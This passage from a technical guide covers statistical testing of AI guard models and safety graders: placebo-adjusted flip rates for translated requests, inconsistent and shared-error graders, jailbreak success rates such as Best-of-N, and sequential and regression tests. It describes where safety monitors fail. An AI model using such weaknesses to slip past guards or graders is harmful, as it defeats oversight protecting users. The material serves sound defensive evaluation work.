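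### Translated requests and a whitespace placebo

Rewording tests need a noise floor too, because some verdicts would have flipped without the rewording. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) measured it with a placebo in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They tested guard models that receive the user's request, an AI agent's history and its next proposed tool call, and decide whether to block the call.

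Their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, has 1,220 fixed, labelled steps, 868 safe and 352 unsafe, from recorded agent runs with 58 different user requests. The researchers translated only the request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They left file names, dates and amounts unchanged, and kept the history, proposed action and label identical byte for byte. In the placebo condition, they kept the request in English and changed only its spacing, adding a space at the end and reducing any double spaces to single ones. They also wrote or generated six English rewordings of each request.

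They ran 19 guard models. Those hosted by a provider judged every case three times, at temperature 0 where the interface offered that setting. The models that the researchers hosted themselves used greedy decoding and ran once. To isolate the effect of a translation, Demirkiran and Ernstberger subtract each model's own placebo flip rate:

placebo-adjusted flip rate = flip rate under translation − flip rate under placebo.

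ShieldAgent, a model trained to check agents, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili and 1.6% under the placebo. Its adjusted rate is 12.1 − 1.6 = 10.5 percentage points.

| Guard model | Placebo (noise floor) | Human rewording in English | Turkish | Turkish, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 1.6 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
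| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 4.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| TS-Guard | 4.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.7 | 14.9 | – | – |

*Percentage of verdicts that differ from those on the original request. The last column is in percentage points, and some values differ from the simple subtraction by 0.1 because of rounding.*

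Almost all of GLM 5.2's flips also occur when only the spacing changes. Without this placebo, GLM 5.2 and Nemotron would seem equally sensitive to Turkish. gpt-oss-120b is so noisy that an effect of one or two points would be hard to detect.

The subtraction is approximate because some verdicts flip twice and end up where they started. If noise flips a share *n* of verdicts and translation independently flips a share *t*, the observed rate is *t* + *n* − 2*tn*, and subtracting *n* leaves *t*(1 − 2*n*). This understates the effect of translation by only 3% for ShieldAgent, but would understate it by 25% at gpt-oss-120b's noise level. The placebo also combines ordinary rerun noise with any reaction to the spaces, and the two can't be separated for the models that ran only once.

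English rewording had little effect here. Averaged over the six rewordings, no general-purpose model's flip rate exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.4 points. Two differences in method could explain why this seems to contradict Pinneri and Louizos, who reworded the text that the guard model had to judge and counted any flip within a set of rewordings. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded only the request that gives the context for an action, and they compared one rewording at a time. The shop's filter judges customers' messages directly, so the figures from Pinneri and Louizos are closer to its situation.

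A flip shows that at least one of two verdicts is wrong, but not which one. The researchers could check this in LinguaGuardBench because its steps are labeled as harmless or unsafe. Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 4.1 percentage points more of the harmless steps with Turkish requests than with English ones. The smaller Nemotron Nano 9B missed 7.4 points more of the unsafe steps with Amharic requests. Although ShieldAgent was the least stable model, it did better on harmless steps outside English, blocking 44% of them in English and 4 to 8 points fewer in each of the other languages.

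Verdicts can also be perfectly stable because the model ignores the part of the input that changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language and when the researchers removed the request altogether (all 3,660 matched). It was also the most accurate model, so the history and the proposed action were apparently enough to judge the cases in this benchmark. But the benchmark can't show how the model would handle an action that is acceptable only because the user asked for it.

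The results rest on only 58 requests, and a few of them caused many of the flips. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps that followed a request for a Paris hotel recommendation, but 92% when the request was in Turkish. The researchers say their confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so they used back-translation and two language models to check that the meaning was unchanged. After these checks, they corrected four Amharic requests, including one where "both lunch and dinner" had become "lunch or dinner". So even a test without labels can depend on a model's judgment of meaning.

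### Graders that change their marks

Model graders are attractive because they can mark free text that people don't have time to read. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, describes them as increasingly the default for evaluating AI systems in companies, often in panels of several models. A filter that returns only "allow" or "block" does not need a grader if the test cases have labels. Testers use graders to produce those labels, to assess a guard model's rationale or to decide whether a chat model has refused.

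Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined the grader in aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1. Items near the pass-fail boundary got different marks on identical runs, with disagreement of up to about 50% over 20 runs on a single item. A developer whose system failed on such an item could run the evaluation again until it passed.

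Setting the temperature to 0 reduced these flips but did not stop them. Of seven borderline items, one or two still got inconsistent marks even when the software allowed only the most probable token at each step. The experiment covered 690 calls to models from two providers, but its seven items were chosen for being borderline, so it can't show how many marks would change in a typical evaluation. The newest Claude models no longer accept a temperature, as *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* also records, so even this partial fix is unavailable for them. Unset temperatures are easy to overlook. Larsen, for example, ran one of two graders at temperature 0 and left the other at the provider's default of 1.

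*Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which graders repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Even at 95%, marking 1,000 stored replies twice would change about 50 marks. A score that adds up many marks is more likely to change between runs than a single mark is. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) had models grade 23 students' homework five times. With gpt-4.1, 15 students got the same total every time, but only three did with gpt-5, which could not run below temperature 1.

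How much variation in a grader's scores matters depends on how the scores are used. In a small test of a grader for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) found that the typical spread of repeated scores grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores ranked the replies equally well at each temperature. A noisy grader is therefore acceptable for comparing two systems by their average scores, but not for a regression test that looks for individual cases that have gone wrong.

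A tester can also use changed marks to find cases that need a human reviewer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked graders which of two replies was safer and found that some changed their choice between runs at temperature 0. The paper attributes this partly to near-ties between the two replies and recommends repeating such runs and averaging the results.

### Graders that agree and are wrong

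A grader can be perfectly consistent and still be a poor oracle. Lyu and Rahmani cite two graders in commercial use that had a run-to-run reliability above 0.95 but a severe bias towards replies in a particular position.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a poster by Schwinn and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested four safety graders against human labels that the researchers had collected. Two of the graders, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard, are also guard models, so this is one of the few studies that bears on both grading and guarding. The graders judged four chat models' replies to 100 harmful requests, sent either directly or with one of four jailbreak methods. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each model and attack, the graders did little better than chance. One grader correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to direct requests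 and at best 58% of Gemma 27B's. The paper gives the average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Changing the threshold did not help, because harmful and harmless replies got similar scores.

These figures cover only difficult cases. People labelled a reply only if another grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged it as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any grader recognises. A grader that correctly judges 99% of 900 plain refusals and 57% of 100 flagged replies has an overall accuracy of about 95%. This may partly explain why earlier studies found better agreement between graders and people. For a regression test, the difficult replies matter more, because an update rarely changes a plain refusal.

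According to the human labels, only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful. False alarms inflate the measured success of attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, for example, sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the grader flags any of the replies. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, then 1,000 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

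Schwinn and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. If an attack's reported success rate is 60% and the grader's precision on its replies is 25%, the corrected rate is 15%. In one comparison, the correction moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful. But the correction accounts only for false alarms. Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT had passed, so the study can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

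Using several graders is a common safeguard, but it fails if they make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement with a score of 1 − H(*p*), where *p* is the share of graders that call a reply harmful and H is the binary entropy, a measure of how evenly a vote is split:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

With four graders, a unanimous vote has an agreement score of 1, a 3–1 vote 0.19 and a 2–2 vote 0. On several of the harmful requests, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When three graders misjudged a reply, the fourth was also considerably less accurate than usual. A unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that a mark is correct, but a split vote can still identify replies for human review.

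Style is one likely source of shared mistakes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) report in *Know Thy Judge* that changes such as a different output style can shift a safety grader's error rate by up to 0.24. According to Schwinn and colleagues, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that an apology at the start of a reply could shift graders' preferences by up to 98%. If an update makes a chatbot apologise more often, a grader may report an improvement in safety when only the tone has changed.

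### Testing the grader

A tester can measure a grader's own noise by having it mark the same stored replies several times. The tester can also run a metamorphic test on these replies, such as adding "I'm sorry" to a harmful one. If the mark changes, the grader is responding to tone. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a tool for testing graders published by the research organisation RAND, lists other weaknesses worth checking, including a preference for long answers or for the grader's own output, and sensitivity to the wording of its instructions.

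The grader's model and instructions need to stay fixed while the tester compares two versions of a filter, because a change in the grader could look like a regression in the filter. If the grader has to change, the tester has to regrade both versions' stored outputs. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used one version of Claude to grade 16 models and a later version for four others. Other graders marked 100 of the answers again to check the grading, and they agreed on 89% to 94% (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.88). This is a useful check on consistency, but the graders may share the same errors.

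Only people can check for shared errors, and they need to read replies that the grader passed as well as those it flagged. Changed marks need particular attention. Kadadekar had a person read 63 apparent flips and found that only 17 were real. Reviewers should not see the grader's mark before giving their own, or they may simply agree with it. Where code can verify part of an answer, its result can override the grader's mark on that part.

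Cases without a valid mark need checking too. Lyu and Rahmani used a language model to classify 200 prompts, and it returned an unusable answer for eight of them, all harmful prompts about self-harm. Leaving these out would have removed only 4% of the data, but all of it from the category that the shop's guard model is meant to catch. The researchers recorded these failures instead of filling in a default answer.

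Tamba recommends reporting the grader's disagreement alongside the score. For the shop, a report might state that 184 of 200 rationales were sound, that the grader changed 6 of the 200 marks on a second marking, and that reviewers disagreed with it on 4 of the 50 they read. If the previous version scored 186, readers can see that the grader alone could account for the drop.

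## How many repeats does a test need, and when should it fail?

With a trusted label for each case, a tester can mark every run as right or wrong, but one mark is weak evidence about a learned filter. Let *p* be the probability that the filter gives the wrong verdict on a particular case. If the runs are independent, the filter gets *n* of them right in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the tester sees at least one failure with probability

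1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose the shop's filter misses the message to the despairing customer in 5% of runs. One run has a 5% chance of exposing the problem, ten runs have a 40% chance, and 59 runs have a 95% chance. Rarer failures take many more runs to detect.

| Failure rate of the case | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

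### What a clean record proves

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when no run fails. If the filter failed on 1% of runs, 300 runs without a failure would happen only 4.9% of the time. After 300 such runs, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*pn*), which is about 0.05 when *pn* is 3, so the 95% upper bound after *n* runs without a failure is about 3/*n*.

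For small *n* the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is somewhat lower than 3/*n* but still high. Five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, and twenty with one as high as 14%. The one to three responses per prompt that Larsen recommends at low temperatures may reveal the majority label, but they can't rule out a dangerous minority of responses.

The textbook confidence interval, which is the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when a test has recorded no failures. The estimated standard error is then zero, so a single passing run would be enough to conclude that the filter is perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem, with fewer than a few hundred data points.

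### Why an all-green suite is the wrong target

Many teams release only when every test case passes. Suppose the reference set has 500 cases and each has a 1% chance of failing even though nothing has changed. At least one case will then fail in 99.3% of test runs (1 − 0.99^500). Even at 0.16%, the corrected rate that Kadadekar found for refusals under different batch sizes, about 55% of test runs would contain a failure. Keeping false alarms to 5% of test runs would require each case to fail by chance no more than about once in 10,000 runs.

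If tests fail every day, a team may stop checking the failures. Ordinary software has the same problem with flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites a study of the Firefox browser in which developers ignored flaky test failures and users then reported far more crashes.

How strongly a failure suggests that an update broke a case depends on how often that case fails by chance. Suppose an update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a given case, and a broken case fails on every run. If an unbroken case fails by chance in 1% of runs, the probability of a real break is only 9% after one failure but 91% after two in a row. For a near-tie that fails by chance in 40% of runs, the probability is still below 1% after two failures in a row. Testers therefore need each case's own failure history, because using the suite's average failure rate would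 overstate the evidence from unstable cases and understate it from stable ones.

Another option is to tolerate a certain number of red cases. If each of 500 cases has a 1% chance of turning red, five will be red on average. Ten or more will be red in only about 3% of test runs, so the team could stop a release at ten. But if an update completely breaks three cases, the total reaches ten less than a quarter of the time. A rule that counts all cases alike would therefore usually let through an update that had stopped blocking three messages that encourage self-harm.

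Testing each case separately avoids this, but the tester then has to correct for running 500 tests at once. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a single-author technical report on regression testing for AI agents, uses the Holm correction. For each case, the tester calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as bad as the one observed if the case is fine. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/500 to count as a failure, the next below 0.05/499, and so on until one is above its limit. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the suite at 5% or less.

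Correcting for the number of cases tested makes real failures harder to detect. Suppose the tester runs each case 20 times and tolerates a failure rate of 1%. Two failures are enough to reject a case if it is the only one tested, but each case needs four if there are 500. If an update raises one case's failure rate to 20%, the higher threshold reduces the chance of detecting the change from 93% to 59%.

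### Rules for turning runs into a verdict

Suppose the shop accepts a 1% failure rate on a certain case but wants to know if the rate rises to 5% or more. The table gives the chance that each rule marks the case red, so the 1% column shows the false alarm rate and the other columns show how often each rule detects a real problem.

| Rule | Runs | 1% | 5% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1 | 1 | 5 | 30 | 60 |
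| Retry until it passes, at most three tries | 1 to 3 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.7 | 21.6 |
| Majority of three | 3 | 0.03 | 0.7 | 21.6 | 64.8 |
| Red if fewer than 85% are right | 8 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 74.5 | 99.1 |
| Red if four or more are wrong | 132 | 4.4 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Green only if the upper bound is at most 5% | 59 | 45 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Sequential test | varies | 3 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

*Percentage of tests in which the case turns red, by its true failure rate. The runs are independent.*

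Retrying a test until it passes hides almost every problem except a complete break. With a limit of three tries, a case that fails in 30% of runs fails the test only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Yet this rule is common in ordinary software. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google's Chromium browser project reruns a failed test up to five times and accepts the build if any rerun passes. With six tries in total, even a case that fails in 60% of runs fails the test less than 5% of the time. Reruns also use substantial resources. According to *What Made This Test Flake?* (2022), Google has reported using 2% to 16% of its automated testing resources for them.

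In a conventional program, a flaky failure often comes from the test environment, such as a timeout, and retrying the test can be reasonable. With a sampling filter, the variation comes from the filter itself, and a message it misses in production reaches the customer without a retry. A 30% failure rate in the test therefore means that 30% of such messages get through.

Taking the majority of three runs is less extreme but has the same bias. It lowers failure rates that are below 50% and raises those that are above. That suits a tester who only wants to know the usual verdict. For a harmful message that gets through three times in ten, the test passes almost four times out of five.

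A test can check the failure rate against a threshold. Huo and colleagues want test frameworks for agents to support such assertions about the distribution of results over repeated runs. Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) describes running each query eight times and requiring, for example, that 85% of runs select the right tool. The guide advises starting with thresholds 5 to 10 points below the target and treats a false-failure rate above roughly 5% as a sign that the thresholds are too strict.

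With eight runs, seven correct make 87.5% and six make 75%, so thresholds of 80% and 85% both require seven correct runs. A threshold of 90%, which also appears in the guide's sample settings, would require all eight runs on a single query to be correct. An agent with a true accuracy of 85% would fail the 85% test 34% of the time. Red Hat calls its method pass@k, but that name usually means at least one success in *k* attempts. A team that implemented the usual meaning would again be retrying until the test passes.

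Of the two longer fixed tests in the table, the 132-run test keeps a case green unless there is strong evidence against it, while the 59-run test turns a case green only if the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 5%. With 59 runs, that means no failures, so the test rejects 45% of cases whose failure rate is an acceptable 1%. Allowing one failure requires 93 runs. Allowing two requires 124 runs and reduces these wrongful rejections to 13%. The 59-run test's stricter default is easier to justify for self-harm messages, since a case can't pass just because the team ran too few tests to find evidence against it.

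Bhardwaj adds a third outcome, inconclusive. The method calculates a Wilson interval, a confidence interval that remains usable for small samples and extreme rates, and compares it with the required success rate. A case passes if the whole interval lies above the requirement and fails if the whole interval lies below it. With 50 runs and a requirement of 85%, a case needs at least 48 correct runs to pass and fails with 37 or fewer. A case with 38 to 47 correct runs is inconclusive and needs more runs.

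This is more honest than forcing a decision, but it requires many runs for safety cases. A case with a 99% requirement needs 381 clean runs to pass. Bhardwaj also lets a suite pass only if every case passes, so a large suite with few runs per case will nearly always be inconclusive.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

A fixed number of runs wastes effort on obvious cases. If the filter now misses a message every time, two or three runs are enough to show it. Sequential tests avoid this waste by checking the evidence after each run and stopping once it is clear. Abraham Wald developed the classic example, the sequential probability ratio test, for quality control in the 1940s, and Bhardwaj adapts it for agents.

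The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the filter fails in 1% of runs and that it fails in 5%. It keeps a running score that starts at 1.

- After a wrong verdict, the tester multiplies the score by 0.05/0.01 = 5, because a wrong verdict is five times as likely under the second hypothesis.
- After a right verdict, the tester multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.
- If the score reaches 18, the case is red. If it falls to 0.105, the case is green. Otherwise, the tester runs the case again.

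The limits depend on the error rates the tester accepts. With at most 5% false alarms and 10% missed regressions, the upper limit is 0.90/0.05 and the lower one is 0.10/0.95. Two failures within the first nine runs turn the case red, and 55 clean runs turn it green. After a single early failure, the case needs 95 runs in total to turn green. The test needs about 85 runs on average if the true failure rate is 1% and about 70 if it is 5%. The fixed test with the same error rates always needs 132.

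Bhardwaj reports a larger reduction in runs. In an experiment with four language models and three kinds of agent task, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs, 78% fewer than the fixed test's 100. But every run passed, and nobody had introduced a regression for the test to find, so 22 is the number of runs the test needs when nothing fails. The experiment can't show how many regressions the shorter test would miss, and Bhardwaj lists experiments with deliberately introduced regressions as still in preparation. The paper's worked example also gives averages of 52 and 34 runs for a sequential test, while its formulas give about 54 in both cases.

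The same experiment also recorded a "fingerprint" of the agent's behaviour, including its tool use and the structure of its steps, to get more information from each run. Bhardwaj reports that this method had 86% power to detect behavioural changes, while pass-or-fail testing had none. Since the pass rate never moved and Bhardwaj describes no deliberate change, it is unclear how many detections were false alarms. A filter's fingerprint could also change when its rationale gets longer but its verdict stays the same.

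Stopping early is safe only with a method designed for it. Running an ordinary significance test after every batch of runs and stopping at the first significant result makes false alarms more likely. For normally distributed measurements, ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%. Similarly, *CELEUS* (2026) warns that a 95% confidence interval may not keep its stated coverage if the evaluator updates it repeatedly and uses it to decide when to stop.

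The remedy in *CELEUS* is an e-process, a running score that works like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check the score after every run and reject the hypothesis as soon as it reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The running score in Wald's test is an example. If the true failure rate is 1%, each run multiplies the score by 1 on average (0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.95/0.99 = 1). *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the idea to audits where the tester also chooses the next inputs based on earlier results.

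*CELEUS* reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated samples than other methods. It does this by choosing which items to label, and it treats each item's result as fixed. It could help the shop estimate a filter's overall error rate from a large pool of unlabelled messages, but it does not reduce the number of repeats that one unstable message needs.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating tests on an item, or a whole group of items, when the estimated success rate is precise enough. By default, this means a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide. In nine experiments with about 200 items and ten repeats each, on maths, science, general knowledge and writing tasks, the tool would have skipped 57% to 97% of the planned runs. The resulting scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on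 average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Continuous scores allowed the largest savings, averaging 95%, compared with 73% for right-or-wrong marks. A guard model that returns a score may offer a similar advantage, because a message that scores far from the threshold on every run needs fewer repeats than it would if the test recorded only whether each verdict was correct.

The tool estimates how often a model succeeds, so a tester still needs a separate rule for deciding whether the filter has got worse. In a simulation, the tool's intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, despite a nominal coverage of 94%. The tool runs for longer when the measured rate is below 1%, to avoid stopping before a rare event appears, but none of the nine experiments had a rate that low. A team should score misses as 1 rather than correct verdicts, because a good filter would otherwise have a rate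 near 100%, where this safeguard does not apply.

### Why a thousand runs may count as a hundred

Repeats of one case can't replace different cases. Suppose the shop runs 100 messages ten times each, and the filter gets ten of the messages wrong every time and the other 90 right every time. The error rate is 10%. If the tester treats the 1,000 verdicts as independent, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. But the repeats added no information, so the correct standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 points, which makes the confidence interval more than three times as wide.

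Statisticians call such groups of related results clusters. If each cluster has *k* results and the correlation within clusters is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than the naive calculation suggests by a factor of

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ.

In the example, ρ is 1 and *k* is 10, so the variance is ten times what the naive calculation gives, and the standard error is 3.2 times. If each message instead failed at random in 10% of runs, ρ would be 0 and the naive calculation would be right. Chat models' refusals seem closer to the first case, since more than half of the prompts in Larsen's data got the same label in all 20 responses. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing model evaluations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones.

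Different cases can form clusters too. Fifty rewordings of the refund complaint test one idea, and the filter may get most of them wrong for the same reason. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's agent benchmark has 1,220 steps but only 58 user requests, or about 21 steps per request. If the correlation within a request were 0.2, the variance would be five times what it would be if the steps were independent, and the 1,220 steps would provide as much information as 244 independent ones.

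The simplest correction is to average the results within each cluster and calculate the standard error from those averages. If clusters differ greatly in size, the tester can randomly resample whole clusters with replacement and measure how much the error rate varies between samples. Either way, the number of clusters matters more than the number of verdicts, and the intervals are still unreliable when there are only a few clusters.

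With a fixed testing budget, a tester estimating the filter's overall error rate on self-harm messages usually learns more from running a new message than from rerunning an old one. Measuring how reliably the filter blocks one particular message requires repeated runs of that message.

### Repeats under the same server conditions

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* also assumes that the runs are independent. This is nearly true of a filter that samples with a new seed each time, but not of a filter that uses greedy decoding on an idle server, because a rerun under the same conditions repeats the same arithmetic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw tokens change only when the batching changed.

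Three hundred greedy runs without a failure on a quiet night may therefore amount to one observation, which would not justify the 1% bound. Suppose the tester instead makes 30 runs under each of ten conditions that differ in batch size, server load and machine. If the results within each condition are always identical, the effective number of runs is ten. If no run fails, the tester can conclude only that at most 26% of such conditions cause a failure, and only if the ten are a fair sample of the conditions in production. Kadadekar recommends testing at the batch setting that the live service uses, which makes the sample more relevant but not larger.

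For filters that use greedy decoding, the margin is a better guide to where repeats are worthwhile. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, all 62 changed tokens came from the 4.3% of steps where the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart. The limit will differ for a guard model, but a team can measure its own and concentrate repeats on the cases near the threshold.

Bhardwaj lists two further threats to independence. Some providers store answers and return the same one for an identical request, so repeated runs look more consistent than they are. The provider may also change the model partway through a test. Bhardwaj varies the temperature and the seed to avoid getting stored answers. Changing the seed is harmless, but changing the temperature means testing a different filter from the one in production. It is better to turn off the storage where the provider allows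 it. To guard against model changes, a tester can keep the test short and run the cases in random order, so that a change midway affects all categories equally.

### Severe cases and unstable cases

Some failures do more harm than others. If the shop's filter wrongly blocks a complaint about a refund, a customer is annoyed, but if it lets through encouragement of self-harm, someone may die. A single rule for all 500 test cases will be too lax for the severe ones or too strict for the rest.

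For a small group of severe cases, the team can stop a release after any wrong verdict. Running 20 such messages 300 times each takes 6,000 calls, which is manageable for a small classifier. Unless the label or the test software is at fault, a failure means the filter really did let the message through. The problem may not be new, since the previous version may have failed just as often. Someone has to investigate the failure even if a rerun passes. These tests can still miss rare failures. If the filter misses one of these messages once in 1,000 runs, 300 runs will show a failure only 26% of the time.

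For the other cases, the team can set a limit on the failure rate in each category, based on the noise floor and clustered standard errors. Individual cases that often fail by chance need separate treatment. In *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021), which covers flaky tests in ordinary software, practitioners describe rerunning new tests several times before adding them to the main suite, calculating a flakiness score from each test's history, and quarantining unstable tests so that their failures no longer stop a release.

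Quarantine is risky if nobody looks at the results again. Haben and colleagues studied 10,000 consecutive builds of Chromium and found that tests that were flaky at some point had revealed more than a third of all regression faults. They also tested models that predict flakiness from a test's source code. When the models labelled a test flaky, they were right 99.2% of the time, but a team that ignored those tests' failures would have missed 76.2% of the regression faults. Tests that were correctly labelled flaky but had found a real fault on that occasion account for 20 of these 76 percentage points. They counted a failure as a fault only if every rerun also failed, so the results leave out intermittent regressions, which are the kind to expect from a learned filter.

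The shop can instead keep its unstable cases on a visible list, with each case's usual failure rate, the number of runs used to measure it and the person responsible. The cases stay in the test, with alarm limits based on their past failure rates. If the filter has wrongly blocked the refund complaint in 30% of runs, the tester can run it 50 times per release and raise an alarm at 21 or more wrong verdicts. Chance alone would trigger the alarm in just under 5% of releases, and if the failure rate doubled to 60%, the test would almost certainly detect it. Severe cases do not belong on this list. If the filter blocks encouragement of self-harm in only seven runs out of ten, that instability is a defect, and the team has to fix the filter or add another check that catches the message.

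## How is a real regression found when the filter is updated?

After an update, a tester needs to know which failures are new. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because gains on some cases can outweigh losses on others. Suppose the old version of the shop's filter gets 900 of 1,000 labelled cases right and the new version gets 920.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
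| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The update fixed 50 cases (positive flips) and broke 30 (negative flips), but the change in accuracy reflects only the net gain of 20. The negative flips may also be concentrated in cases where errors do the most harm. Suppose 100 of the cases are messages that encourage self-harm, and the update broke 12 of them and fixed only 2. If the old version blocked 95 of these messages, the new one blocks 85, even though overall accuracy rose by two points.

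Regressions were also concentrated in Ma and colleagues' toxicity experiment, where toxic threads made up 42.5% of the GitHub discussions but 90% of the regressions. In a filter, those regressions would be harmful messages that used to be blocked and now get through.

### Negative flip rates and McNemar's test

Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of negative flips by the number of all cases, which gives 30/1,000 = 3.0%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of cases that the old version got right, which gives 30/900 = 3.3%.

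The choice of denominator matters little for an accurate filter but a great deal for a weak one. In one of Sheng and Lu's comparisons, an old model solved 449 of 5,000 problems, and its successor failed 248 of those 449. That is 55% of the problems the old model had solved but about 5% of the whole set. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the denominator is given.

Yan and colleagues also compare the rate of negative flips with the rate expected by chance. If the new version's 80 errors were independent of the old version's, 72 of the 900 cases the old version got right (8%) would become wrong. The actual number, 30, is 42% of that. Some negative flips are likely even when a developer retrains a model with no intended change. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed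 on 10.4% of the images.

McNemar's test shows whether the change in accuracy could be chance. It ignores the cases on which both versions were right or both were wrong. If the update had no effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, so the test compares the two counts:

(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5.0.

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, and 5.0 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. A test that treated the two results as coming from separate sets of 1,000 messages would give a p-value of about 0.12, because it would not account for both versions judging the same messages.

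The result supports the claim that the new version is more accurate overall, but it doesn't show whether the update broke anything. The statistic would be zero even if there were 300 flips in each direction. The test is more useful within a category. The self-harm messages had 12 negative flips and 2 positive ones, and an exact calculation gives a p-value of 0.013 for the loss.

### Comparing a version with itself

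Some of the 30 negative flips may be noise. Suppose both versions judge each of 50 borderline cases correctly 90% of the time, and all other verdicts are repeatable. Two runs of the old version would then disagree on each borderline case with a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. On average, they would disagree on about nine cases, with four or five flips in each direction.

| Comparison | Negative flips | Positive flips |
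|---|---|---|
| Old version, run twice | about 4.5 | about 4.5 |
| Old version against new version | 30 | 50 |

Noise explains about 4 or 5 of the 30 negative flips. A single self-comparison gives a rough estimate, since the number of disagreements could easily be anywhere from 4 to 14. Averaging over all 45 pairs from ten runs of the old version gives a steadier one.

An update can make a filter less repeatable, so the tester should also compare repeated runs of the new version with each other. Ma and colleagues found that after one update, a model had similar accuracy but gave less consistent answers across 20 runs on the same input. If a filter used to block a message every time and now blocks it nine times in ten, it has got worse, but a single comparison will usually miss the change.

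Subtracting the noise gives the number of real regressions but doesn't identify them. To identify them, the tester can run both versions ten more times on each of the 30 cases. A borderline case will typically come out right about nine times with either version, while a case that the update broke will come out right clearly less often with the new version. The original runs should not count, because the tester picked these cases based on the new version's errors in those runs.

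Fisher's exact test shows how large a drop has to be. The table assumes that the old version was right in all ten runs.

| New version right | Chance of a split at least this bad if nothing changed |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 50% |
| 8 of 10 | 24% |
| 7 of 10 | 11% |
| 6 of 10 | 4% |
| 5 of 10 | 2% |

Ten runs can therefore confirm a collapse but not a modest decline, especially after a correction for testing 30 cases at once. Under the Holm correction, the clearest case would need at least seven failures in ten runs.

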